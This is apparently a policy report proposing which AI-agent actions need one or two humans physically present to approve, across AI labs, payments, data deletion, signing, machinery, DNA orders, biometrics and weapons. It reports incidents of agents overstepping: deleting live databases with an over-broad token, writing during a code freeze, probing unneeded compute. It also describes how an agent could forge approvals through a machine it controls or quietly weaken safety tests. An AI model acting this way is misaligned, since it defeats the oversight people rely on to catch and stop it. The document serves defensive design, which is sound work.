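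The approvers need a list of every route by which people will reach the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. During that time, the filters did not run on traffic through the platforms the company used to collect human feedback, which about 50,000 people could access. No agent caused the lapse, and two signatures on the main launch would not have prevented it. Someone would have had to send a test request through each route and check whether the filter blocked it.

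### Computing power and further agents

Both of these actions add up, so each needs a cumulative limit. If an agent starts ten others and each new agent starts ten more, there are 11,111 agents after four rounds. A cap on the total number of agents descended from the first stops this early, and a rule that no agent may give another more permissions than it has keeps the new agents within the first one's limits. When the cap is reached, a person can ask what the extra agents are for.

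Moving computing power between projects, which also looks like bookkeeping, switches off a monitor if it takes power from the machines that run it. Such a transfer should be treated as a change to monitoring, even if the request describes it as saving money. Webull reported that the OpenAI agent that started a session with permissions it didn't need also explored other computing resources without a clear reason. Such behaviour is easier to spot when agents have a fixed allocation of computing resources.

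Starting further agents comes close to something that many scientists want to forbid. In March 2024, researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI must not be "able to" copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, would also have developers demonstrate to national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

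"Assistance" means more than a touch, because a person who assists does part of the work, as someone carrying the encrypted drive in the security draft would. "Able to" is also strict, since it rules out an agent that could copy itself but has so far chosen not to.

Read strictly, though, the line forbids common practice. An agent that starts a second agent on the same model has in one sense copied itself, and agents at AI companies already do part of the research that produces their successors. The signatories did not define how much of the work a person must do. A workable reading would require two people whenever weights leave the store or a new model goes into use, and would let the cap cover extra agents on the company's own monitored machines.

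### Why most of the work has to go ungated

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimates, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Requiring a person to authorize each change Claude writes would now cover nearly all of the company's code contributions.

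OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of the workload for approvers. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reported that an automated monitor had analysed tens of millions of sessions by the company's coding agents in five months. At a cautious 20 million, that is about 130,000 sessions a day. If each session contained one action that needed a touch to authorize, and each touch took thirty seconds, approvals would take about 1,100 hours a day, the full working day of some 140 people. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts that needed human review in those five months, roughly seven a day, and many came from deliberate tests.

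The actions in the table's two-person column are a much smaller burden. If there were ten requests a week and each took two people fifteen minutes, they would take five hours of staff time a week. These few actions justify that time because they change who controls the models. An agent that cannot export weights, widen its own access or disable monitoring can still do damage, but the company keeps the ability to notice and stop it.

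People may also pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests to run an action but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The gap suggests that users read the plans, but it does not measure how well they catch harm, since many presumably reject a plan because they wanted different work. An automated check is the better choice for routine commands, and it caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's own trial.

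### Harm that no gate sees

The strongest objection to a short list is that an agent can do serious harm without taking any action on it. NDTV reported that Anthropic, in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, warned that a model writing large amounts of critical code for AI developers or governments could insert security flaws or manipulate decisions. The Next Web reported that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

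Suppose an agent writes the safety tests for a new model and makes them slightly too easy. Two careful people read the results, come to the room and release the model. The requirement for physical presence was met, and the agent needed no special permission for what it did. Security engineers face a similar problem inside the chips that run the models. Thiergart and colleagues note that an attacker may combine individually authorized operations to smuggle out data.

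Anthropic plans to record and search ordinary work instead of holding it for approval. By January 2027 it aims for an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all critical development activity and AI that searches them for concerning behaviour by people or models. Such a system can cover more activity than approvers can, but it usually finds harm afterwards and only where the records are complete. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the disclosures in Anthropic's August risk report, a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The searching models may also share the blind spots of the models they monitor, especially if both come from the same company.

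The objection is a good reason to add other checks, such as having people or a different company's model write some of the safety tests, but not to require in-person approval for ordinary work. An approver who sees thousands of harmless-looking changes will not find the one that makes a test too easy.

People do need to read one part of the ordinary work, the code for the gates. An agent that can edit the program that checks signatures can get past it without stealing a key. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code, and in 2025 it was using Claude to help review routine ones. For the few programs that enforce the two-person column, two engineers should read every changed line without relying on a model's summary, then sign the finished version. This is realistic only if those programs stay small. Two people can read 2,000 lines in a day or so, but if the programs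 grow to 200,000 lines, they will end up signing code they have not read.

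## Actions elsewhere: money, data, machinery and weapons

Most organizations have no model weights to guard, but their agents can spend money, delete records and run equipment. Laws and industry rules already cover many of these actions, and most of these rules require a human decision but not physical presence. The two requirements are separate, since a manager can click "approve" on a laptop without giving any evidence of being present, and a technician who loads a laboratory machine may not know what it will make. The verdicts in this section use the same five levels as before and are judgements, except where a law already settles the matter.

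### Purchases with and without the buyer

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets rules for purchases that agents make. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* provides for two kinds of purchase. If the human buyer is present, the agent fills a basket, the merchant signs its contents and price, and the buyer sees that exact purchase on a screen and approves it. If the buyer is not present, they have approved a set of limits in advance. The agent later signs a purchase with its own key, and the merchant and the payment provider check the purchase against those limits.

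In both cases the buyer gives approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run fixed code without a language model. That is a good rule, but "present" has a weak meaning here. The signature may come from the buyer's own credential, but AP2's *Flow Examples* also allows a company on a trusted list of agent providers to sign with its own key instead. If the company signs, the bank has only its assertion that the buyer approved. The same company may also run the agent, the screen and the payment service. A bank that wants evidence of presence should accept only a credential that the buyer unlocks with a physical act.

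AP2 also forbids an agent from reusing an advance approval unless the first purchase attempt failed. A faulty or hostile agent may ignore this rule, so the payment provider should keep its own record of which approvals an agent has used.

The card networks are building similar schemes. Visa has the buyer confirm an instruction with a passkey, a secret key that a fingerprint, face scan or PIN unlocks on the buyer's device. The agent then receives payment details for one amount at one merchant. Mastercard has gone further in letting agents buy without a human present. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reported that the company launched a virtual card in September that an agent can use without asking before each purchase. Cardholders can cap spending, restrict retailers or require approval at checkout.

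Mastercard keeps a signed record, called Verifiable Intent, of what the cardholder authorized. When Fortune asked who would pay if an agent bought something outside its instructions, the company pointed to this record and did not name anyone. When the buyer is not present for a purchase, Mastercard leaves it to merchants to decide whether they need further confirmation. Merchants have some reason to be careful, since disputes are expensive, but they also want the sale.

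These schemes may soon converge. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes plans by EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, for a shared record of the buyer's intent that banks and merchants could consult before, during and after a payment. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working from the Google and Mastercard designs and wants to distinguish clearly between actions a user starts and actions an agent starts, which a bank must be able to do before it can require presence for any action.

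Many shoppers are reluctant to let an AI agent spend their money. PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments. In a survey of US and British fashion shoppers for the payments company ACI Worldwide, 7% would let an assistant buy without approval once conditions they had set were met. Both surveys measure shoppers' comfort with using agents, not losses from doing so.

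For everyday purchases, a person should be present to set the limits, and an automated check should then handle each purchase within them. If an agent buys the wrong shoes, the buyer can return them. Requiring a person's touch to approve every purchase would also rule out services such as Mastercard's system for payments between machines, which sets permissions and spending limits in advance so that agents can transact at machine speed.

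### Where a payment threshold might sit

The cost test described earlier gives a starting threshold for a company's payments. Suppose a touch costs $5 in staff time and interruption, one payment in 10,000 carries a forged approval, and another one in 10,000 is harmful but reaches a real approver. If the touch requirement stops 95% of the forgeries and the approver catches 30% of the other harmful payments, the check saves an average of 0.0125% of the amount at stake, so it is worth its cost for payments above $40,000. If payments to new payees are ten times as likely to be bad, their threshold falls to $4,000.

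These inputs are guesses, and a small company that could not survive losing $40,000 should set a lower threshold. Payments to new payees need a much lower threshold than payments to familiar ones, and this conclusion depends less on the guesses.

The threshold also has to apply to a running total, as it does for any action an agent can repeat. Since 2019, European banking rules have let a bank skip its usual identity check on an online payment of up to €30, as long as the payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. They also tie the approval code for larger payments to the amount and the payee.

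A business that declines a stronger security check may also lose the right to recover stolen money from its bank. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, the customer generally bears the loss from an unauthorized transfer if it agreed to a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed that procedure in good faith. In 2010 thieves used malware on an employee's computer to send $440,000 from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company. The company had turned down its bank's offer of a system that required two people to approve each transfer. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Choice Escrow had to bear the loss. The owner of an AI agent could also have to bear such a loss if the agent can satisfy the bank's procedure alone.

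### Changing a payee or a spending cap

Changing a supplier's bank details redirects every later payment, even though the change itself moves no money. Criminals who pose as suppliers ask for this change. If a company pays a supplier $30,000 a month and the supplier takes two months to complain, one edit costs the company $60,000 without either payment crossing the $40,000 threshold.

Anyone who can edit the limits on an agent's spending also decides what the automated checks will let through. Under Verifiable Intent, a buyer fixes these limits in advance. An individual's draft published by the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, lists them as the allowed merchants and payees, the range of amounts, the budget and how often payments may recur.

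One person should therefore be present to approve a new payee, and payments to that payee should have a low limit for the first few weeks. Two people should be present to approve a change to an existing payee's bank details or an increase in a company-wide cap. For a change of bank details, one of them should phone the supplier on a number the company already had, since neither can recognize a false account number by sight. Removing a payee or lowering a cap needs no approval.

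Advance limits can also go out of date. The IETF draft points out that limits on payees and amounts do not ensure that an action still fits the circumstances when the agent takes it. An agent with a valid budget might keep ordering parts for a product that the company cancelled that morning. AP2 recommends that an advance approval expire as soon as the agent has had time to finish its task, which limits the damage without requiring anyone to go to a device.

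### Deleting data

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, and its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. According to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*, the founder said the disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

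Abdelwahab gave Railway's own version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found a login token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion command. The token gave access to the whole account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious.

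Railway required approval for deletions on its website but not for commands sent straight to its programming interface, the route used in this case. Data deleted on the website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a command sent to the interface took effect at once, with no undo option. Railway later recovered the data from backups the customer could no longer see, and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

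Requiring a touch would probably have prevented the deletion if Railway had done so on every route. The user expected work on something else, so a request to delete the live database would have stood out. A prompt inside the coding tool would have been weaker protection, because an agent with the token can send the command from another program. But the 48-hour delay would also have saved the data, without needing an approver.

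Presence would have helped less in another case. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how a Claude Code agent working for Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, created duplicates by mistake and then deleted the live database while trying to remove the duplicates. Someone who knew about the duplicates would have expected a deletion and might well have touched the key. Only a screen listing what the command would delete would have shown the mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. Afterwards Grigorev left the agent as it was and added backups, daily tests of restoring them, and deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion until someone turns it off.

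A written instruction is not a gate, because it works only if the agent obeys it. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent could still write to the database during the freeze.

By default, agents should delete live data only through a system that keeps it recoverable for some days and automatically checks that the recovery copy exists. One person should be present for a large deletion that cannot have this recovery period. Two people should be present to destroy data before the period ends, delete backups, or shorten how long the organization keeps them, because each of these removes the means of recovery. AWS advises that higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for standing grants or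 need regular reconfirmation, and permanent deletion should be ineligible.

The main difficulty is that the law requires some deletions. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, normally within a month, and a company with millions of customers cannot send two employees to a room for each request. Erasing one customer's records can stay automatic, with a delay of a few days, which fits within that month. A daily limit on the number of records erased would catch an agent that tried to erase everyone's records.

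### Access rights and signing keys

The levels for access rights at an AI company also suit other organizations, except that the two-person requirement covers backups and payment limits instead of model weights. The PocketOS token is a reason to apply the same care when a human creates a credential by hand. Someone who chooses "whole account" because it is the easiest option gives that access to every agent that later finds the token.

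A signing key needs separate treatment because other people's computers act on its signatures. When a software company signs an update, customers' computers install it without further checks, and the company cannot remove it from them afterward. Since June 2023, industry rules have required companies to keep the keys for publicly trusted software signatures in secure hardware. This stops an agent from copying the key, but an agent with access to the signing service can still use the hardware to sign malicious code.

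Test versions can be signed after an automated check, using a key that customers' machines do not trust. For each public release, one person should come to the signing device and approve the digest of the exact file. This requirement limits when and how often a company signs, but the approver cannot tell from a digest whether the code is safe. The code's safety depends on the work done before signing. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malware in updates to SolarWinds' network software, and the company signed and shipped them in the normal way.

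Two people should be required to authorize the use of a root key, which sits at the top of the chain and vouches for all the keys below it. Browser makers and certificate companies already require a person to give a deliberate, direct command before a root key signs a certificate. They also require at least two trusted people in a secure place to back up or recover a certificate company's key. An agent should have no connection to a root key.

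### Machines that can injure people

Since 1989, US factories have required workers to be physically present to restore power to a machine locked off for repair. Under the lockout standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), anyone repairing a machine that could start unexpectedly must first cut off its energy and, if the switch can take a lock, fasten a personal lock to it. If six people work on the machine, each adds a lock and removes it after finishing, so the power cannot return until the last lock comes off.

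The rule gives the decision to the people whom a mistake would injure, rather than to a manager who wants the production line running. It also requires workers to isolate the energy supply itself. OSHA does not accept a push button or selector switch for this, because these act through a control circuit that can fail. Similarly, a software flag that reads "maintenance in progress" does not protect a worker from an agent that can change the flag.

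If a worker goes home with the key, OSHA lets the employer remove the lock after checking that the worker has left the site and trying to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows the lock was removed before they start work again. This exception makes the rule workable, but it is also the obvious way for someone in a hurry to get around the rule, so an agent should never be able to start the process.

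A physical switch gives no protection while it is left in the position that permits changes, because anyone who can reach the system remotely can then make them. Some industrial safety controllers have a key switch that a person must turn to "program" before anyone can change the controller's instructions. At a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, the switch had been left in that position, so intruders who reached the controllers over the network were able to load malware known as Triton. They were discovered after a fault in the malware set off an emergency shutdown.

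An agent can run a machine minute by minute if a separate safety controller enforces limits on speed, pressure and temperature. Control systems adjust many times a second, too fast for a person to approve each movement. Restoring power after maintenance should require every worker who placed a lock to be present. Changing the safety limits should require two people at the machine, one to turn the key and one to compare the new settings with the approved ones. An alarm should sound until the key is back in its normal position. Anyone nearby should be able to stop the machine.

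The European Union has left most of this to its machinery rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers moved machinery to sector-specific rules in 2026 because the machinery regulation and the AI Act might have overlapped. A manufacturer planning presence checks for an agent-run machine should therefore start with the machinery regulation.

### DNA orders and laboratory equipment

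Laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, mostly as short pieces for routine experiments. Since 2009, members of an industry consortium have screened orders for genes from dangerous organisms and checked who their customers are. A 2024 US framework aimed to make such screening a condition of buying DNA with federal research money, and also covered the makers of benchtop machines that produce DNA. In May 2025, an executive order required officials to revise or replace it.

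Customer checks have a gap when an agent orders through a university's account, because the supplier sees a reputable university even if nobody there knows about the order. A named scientist should therefore be present to approve any order outside a list of routine items, and their signature should cover the sequence and the delivery address. If the screening raises a concern, a biosafety officer who does not work on the project should also be present. The officer should refuse any order whose purpose they cannot establish.

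The strongest objection to requiring presence here is that nobody can tell what a DNA sequence does by reading it on a screen, so both approvers depend on the screening result and the stated purpose. The touch is still useful because it identifies a person who can answer the supplier's questions about each unusual order.

In most laboratories, a technician already has to load samples and chemicals by hand, but a technician following an agent's instructions may not know what the experiment is for. An agent can repeat protocols the laboratory has approved, but a new protocol, or an approved one with a new organism or hazardous chemical, should require a qualified person at the equipment who has read the plan. A fully automated laboratory has no technician to raise an alarm, so the equipment itself should block a new protocol until that person signs for it.

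### Identifying people

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is a rare legal provision that specifies how many people must check an AI system's output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a database. The European Commission's *Article 14* text bars the organization using the system from acting or making a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The organization would break this rule if its agent locked a door or cancelled a benefit before two such people had confirmed the match.

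The duty has not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed its start by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. A system on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are the fields where a false match can do the most harm. The check also covers only remote systems. The European Commission gives the example of a stadium that uses facial recognition to keep out banned visitors. If people must step in front of the camera to get in, the system does not count as remote.

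The law requires human decisions but not physical presence, so the two people could both confirm the match from home. An explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows them to come from different organizations and one of them to be the system's operator.

If the consequence is serious, such as detention or loss of income, each of the two reviewers should have to touch a separate device, though they need not be in the same room. They should judge the images before seeing each other's answer. People are poor at matching strangers' faces. In a 2014 experiment by White, Kemp and colleagues, Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone else. If two such officers erred independently, both would accept a false match about 2% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because software tends to select people who look alike, and those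 pairs mislead both reviewers.

### Weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons also concerns human judgement more than physical presence. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that selects its own targets after launch can meet this requirement if the commander understood where it would operate and against what. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before deployment, but there are exceptions, including some weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

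The exceptions exist because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. A person should be present to switch on the defensive mode, for a limited time and area, and should stay at the controls to switch it off. A planned attack that could kill people usually allows more time, so two people should authorize it, one who confirms the target from evidence the agent did not prepare and one with the authority to fire. They should do so through controls that the agent cannot operate. The hardest objection to answer is that an enemy may jam the radio link between a weapon and its operators, and a force that requires last-minute approval could then lose to one that does not.

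The person who decides to use nuclear weapons is usually not at the launch controls. A US president can give the order from almost anywhere, and the crews at the controls carry it out but do not decide whether to use the weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes controls that tie the crews' actions to that order. Crews cannot launch intercontinental missiles without specific coded inputs, and for some weapons the military removes critical components and stores them separately until an authorizing message arrives. The military's two-person rule also keeps any one crew member from acting alone. The manual requires positive control even in a crisis or in war.

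On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement between the two countries, but it was not a treaty and set up no inspections. In December 2024 the US Congress made it policy, in its annual defence law, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action.

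A human decision offers little protection if the human acts on a false warning. The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon made a broader commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. This standard is better, because a president with ten minutes to respond cannot investigate an agent's report of incoming missiles. An agent should not be able to launch weapons or transmit a launch order, and people should check any warning from an agent against sensors it does not control.

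### Verdicts by class

| Action | Level required | People present | Main reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday purchases within set limits | Automated check | None, but one to set the limits | Losses are small and often refundable | Limits go out of date |
| Payments above a threshold or running total | One person present | One; two if the loss could threaten the business | An agent can forge a remote approval | The approver may not recognize a false invoice |
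| Adding a payee | One person present | One | New payees carry more risk | It slows urgent payments |
| Changing a payee's bank details or raising a cap | Two people present | Two | One edit affects every later payment | Small firms may lack a second person |
| Deleting live data that stays recoverable | Automated check | None | The organization can undo it | The recovery copy may not work |
| Deleting backups, or destroying data early | Two people present | Two | It removes the means of recovery | Privacy law requires some deletion |
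| Widening access rights | One or two people present | One; two for backups, payment limits or approvers | New access can defeat other checks | Engineers need access quickly |
| Signing a software release | One person present | One; two for a root key | Customers' machines trust the signature | The approver cannot see flaws in the code |
| Restoring power after maintenance | Everyone with a lock present | One or more | A mistake could kill the worker | An absent worker stops production |
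| Changing a machine's safety limits | Two people present | Two | It removes protection from everyone nearby | Remote sites may have few staff |
| Unusual DNA orders | One person present | One; two if screening raises a concern | An agent can borrow an institution's reputation | People cannot judge a sequence by reading it |
| New laboratory protocols | One person present | One | The person loading the machine may not know the aim | It slows automated research |
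| Acting on a remote biometric match | Two people, each at a device | Two | A false match can cost someone their liberty | Similar faces mislead both reviewers |
| Defensive weapons against sudden attack | One person present to switch on the mode | One | There is no time to approve each shot | The system may misidentify a target |
| Planned attacks that could kill people | Two people present | Two | Nobody can undo a death | Jamming can cut the link to the operators |
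| Launching nuclear weapons | Unavailable to the agent | Human crews under existing rules | The harm has no upper limit | False warnings can still mislead the humans |

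## Choosing the device the approver holds

An approver can give physical authorization with a security key, a bank's card reader, a hardware wallet or a phone. All of these use sound cryptography, but they differ in whether the approver can see the action on a screen the agent doesn't control, and in what information the bank or server can get about the device.

### What happens when someone touches a key

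Security keys follow W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard shared by browsers and websites. The owner first registers the key with a service, such as a bank. The key creates a secret number and a matching public one, and gives the bank only the public one, which can check signatures but not make them. Each later approval takes five steps:

1. The bank generates a challenge and sends it to the browser on the approver's laptop.
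2. The browser combines the challenge with the address of the website that sent it, computes a digest of the result and passes the digest to the key.
3. The key waits for a touch. If the bank requires it, the key also checks a PIN or fingerprint.
4. The key signs the digest together with a short record of its own, which contains a mark for the touch, a mark for the PIN or fingerprint, and usually a running count of signatures.
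5. The bank checks the challenge, the web address, the marks and the signature.

The fresh challenge stops anyone from reusing an old signature, and the web address makes a signature collected by a fake site useless at the real one.

The "user presence" mark means that someone, who could be anyone, touched the key. "User verification" means that the key also matched a PIN, password or fingerprint, so a thief needs more than the stolen key. Even verification doesn't identify a person by name. If two colleagues know the same PIN, or have both enrolled fingerprints on one key, the bank cannot tell them apart.

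A service that wants verification has to set it to "required". The default only states a preference, so a key without a PIN can respond with a touch alone. W3C tells services to ignore the verification mark under any other setting.

Neither mark shows what the person thought they were approving. In an ordinary approval, the key signs its own 37-byte record and a 32-byte digest, 69 bytes in all, whether the request is a login or a $400,000 payment. Nobody can read the payment back out of the digest. A plain key has no screen, so the standard leaves the prompt to the browser. An agent that controls the laptop can therefore show a harmless login prompt while the key signs for the payment.

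Engineers have proposed a Web Authentication extension that would let a device with its own display show the transaction and sign the text it had shown. The W3C working group closed that proposal in April 2025. A participant in the W3C discussion wrote that nobody had ever deployed such an extension, apart from a short-lived experiment on Android.

The key should at least require a new touch for every signature. Some hardware signs any number of requests once its owner has opened a session. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) points out that such hardware cannot distinguish a request the owner intended from one caused by prompt injection.

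### Why the approver needs something the agent cannot reach

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) works out which arrangements can prove that a person approved an action. In its model, the person and the service communicate through a machine that the agent controls completely, such as the person's laptop. In a sound scheme, the service must accept an approval the person gave, provided nobody interferes, and must never accept an approval for an action the person did not see and approve.

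If every message between the person and the service passes through the agent's machine, no scheme can both accept real approvals and reject forged ones. What the person must send to approve a request depends only on what they have seen so far, and the agent has seen all of it too. The agent can therefore run a simulated person on its machine, have the simulation approve a $400,000 payment, and send the bank its reply while the real person sees nothing. The bank receives exactly the messages that a real approval would have produced, so it can't reject the forgery without rejecting real approvals as well.

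The proof assumes that the person and the service share no secret at the start. A password they agreed on at a bank branch is therefore not a counterexample, because they used a channel outside the laptop to share it. The agent doesn't know the password at first, but learns it as soon as the person types it.

The approver needs a trusted means of confirmation that the agent cannot control. This can be a separate device, secure hardware inside the laptop, or a place such as a bank branch. A second device is not always better than a protected part of the first. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that a second device added no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the same machine.

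A trusted device is necessary but not sufficient. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that a sound scheme exists if and only if the device meets two conditions:

1. **Between person and device:** the device can show the person something the agent cannot read, or the person can give the device an input the agent cannot fake.
2. **Between device and service:** the service can send the device something the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something the agent cannot fake.

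If the first condition fails, the agent can read what the device shows and answer in the person's place. If the second fails, the agent can run an imitation device and register it with the service instead.

Meeting either half of each condition is enough. For example, if the agent controls the laptop's keyboard but cannot read the device's screen, the device can show the payment with a new random code and sign only after the person types that code into the laptop. The agent cannot approve a payment the person refused, because it never learns that payment's code.

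Most devices use a button, which is quick but conveys only "yes". The device also needs a trusted display, so that the person can see what they are approving and the device can link the "yes" to that action.

The theorem assumes that the agent has taken over the whole laptop, which is stricter than many companies will think necessary. An agent confined to a sandbox may be unable to click the approval button. The researchers chose the strict assumption because agents have already escaped sandboxes through configuration mistakes. They also assume that the agent cannot press physical buttons and that the service carries out exactly what the person approved. The model does not cover whether the person reads the request.

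### How a service knows which device it is dealing with

When an owner registers a device, the bank can check its attestation, which is the manufacturer's evidence that the device is genuine. The device creates a new key pair and signs the public key with a separate private key that the manufacturer built in. A certificate links the built-in key to the manufacturer. Devices of the same model often share this built-in key, so the bank learns the model but cannot use the key to track an individual owner.

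Without attestation, the marks for touch and verification are weak evidence that either took place. The W3C standard permits authenticators made entirely of software, which can report a touch that never happened. Some authenticators attest to a new key by signing it with that same key, which doesn't show the bank where the key is stored. The bank has to ask for attestation, check it and refuse to register a device that lacks it.

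Attestation can also show whether the owner can copy the secret key out of the device. This matters for the two levels of guarantee that Breckenridge and colleagues define. Under the weak guarantee, the agent cannot forge an approval as long as the person uses the device as intended. Under the strong guarantee, the agent cannot forge one even if the person tries to let it approve actions on their behalf.

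A busy manager who can copy the key might give the copy to an agent, and the bank could not tell the agent's approvals from the manager's. If the key cannot leave the device and each use needs the manager's finger, the manager has to take part in every approval. They can still approve something harmful, but they cannot later claim that the agent approved it without them.

Copyable keys are common because people lose devices. Many cryptocurrency wallets have a recovery phrase the owner can write down, and many passkeys sync between a person's phone and laptop. The US standards agency NIST classifies synced passkeys as exportable and requires a non-exportable key at its highest assurance level. Web Authentication includes a flag that shows whether a key can be backed up, so a service can reject those keys for serious actions.

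### How common devices compare

Breckenridge and colleagues applied these tests to devices in use today and to Countersign, a phone app they built. In the table, a private display is one the agent cannot read.

| Device | Display | Input | Secret key | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a signing device that banks and employers issue | Trusted and private | PIN on its own keypad | Attested, cannot leave | Strong |
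| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Trusted and private | Its own buttons or touchscreen | Attested, cannot leave | Strong |
| Countersign phone app | Trusted, not private | Fingerprint or face | Attested, cannot leave | Strong, but on iPhones only if the operating system is intact |
| Card reader with a bank card | Trusted and private | Its own keypad | The bank made the card, but the owner can lend it | Weak |
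| Security key | None | Touch | Attested, cannot leave | Neither |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Trusted, not private | Fingerprint or face, at the strictest setting | Cannot leave, but the service gets no attestation | Neither |
| World app, which shows that its user is a unique human | Trusted for some actions, not private | Screen tap, which software can fake | Attested if the service insists | Neither |
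| Code-generating app | Never shows the action | Code typed into the laptop | Copyable | Neither |
| Texted or emailed code | Easy to imitate and to read | Code typed into the laptop | None | Neither |

The ratings come from analyzing each design, and for closed products such as Duo and World they rely partly on the makers' documentation.

The security key protects its secret as well as any device in the table and fails only because it has no display. A device with a display can also fail if its owner uses it only to log in. Ledger's *Security Key* explains that an agent cannot open a new session but can work within one the owner has already opened.

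The push app can show the action on a phone, but its activation code appears on the laptop during setup, where an agent could read it and enrol its own key. A company can reduce this risk by setting up phones in person and switching off the fallback to texted codes. If it also trusts Duo to check the phones, show requests accurately and report the answers honestly, it could get the strong guarantee on Android.

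The card reader is secure only if its owner is careful. The reader itself holds no secret, so someone tired of approving payments could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent the PIN.

### What a touch on a YubiKey proves

Makers of security keys describe touch approval more favourably. Yubico released version 5.8 of the built-in software for its YubiKeys on 21 July 2026. Yubico's *Beyond the login* promotes it as a source of "verified human intent" and suggests requiring a touch before an agent alters a live database. An article on the FIDO Alliance's website went further, claiming that such a touch proves "that a human consciously authorized that specific action". According to Yubico's *Code and connections*, developers at an August event built projects that required a tap before an agent could move money or change a database.

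The new software lets the key sign any data a program sends it. An ordinary Web Authentication signature wraps the data in the standard's own format. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* explains that the key signs exactly the bytes it receives, usually a digest computed on the connected computer, and that each signature requires one touch. This makes it easier to tie a signature to one action. But the key still has no screen, so, like other security keys, it falls short of both guarantees.

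Another drawback of signing the bytes unaltered is that the signature no longer covers the marks for touch and verification. An auditor who has only the document, the signature and the public key must therefore learn from another source that the key requires a touch. Yubico also warns developers not to use the feature in production yet, although its *5.8 Firmware Specifics* lists "Agentic approval" among the feature's uses.

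If the service checked the key's attestation and sent a fresh challenge, the signature proves that someone touched that key after the request was made, and that the agent got only one signature from the touch. To get a thousand signatures, an agent would need a thousand touches, which most owners would notice. NIST describes requiring a button press as a countermeasure against malware that logs in without the user's knowledge, and a security key serves that purpose well.

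A second screen can supply much of what the key lacks. Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, co-wrote a description of a system that sends the approver a message such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" through a separate channel. The approver then taps a YubiKey. The approver can see the real request if the message arrives on a phone the agent cannot control, but the separate channel adds little if the message arrives on the laptop where the agent works.

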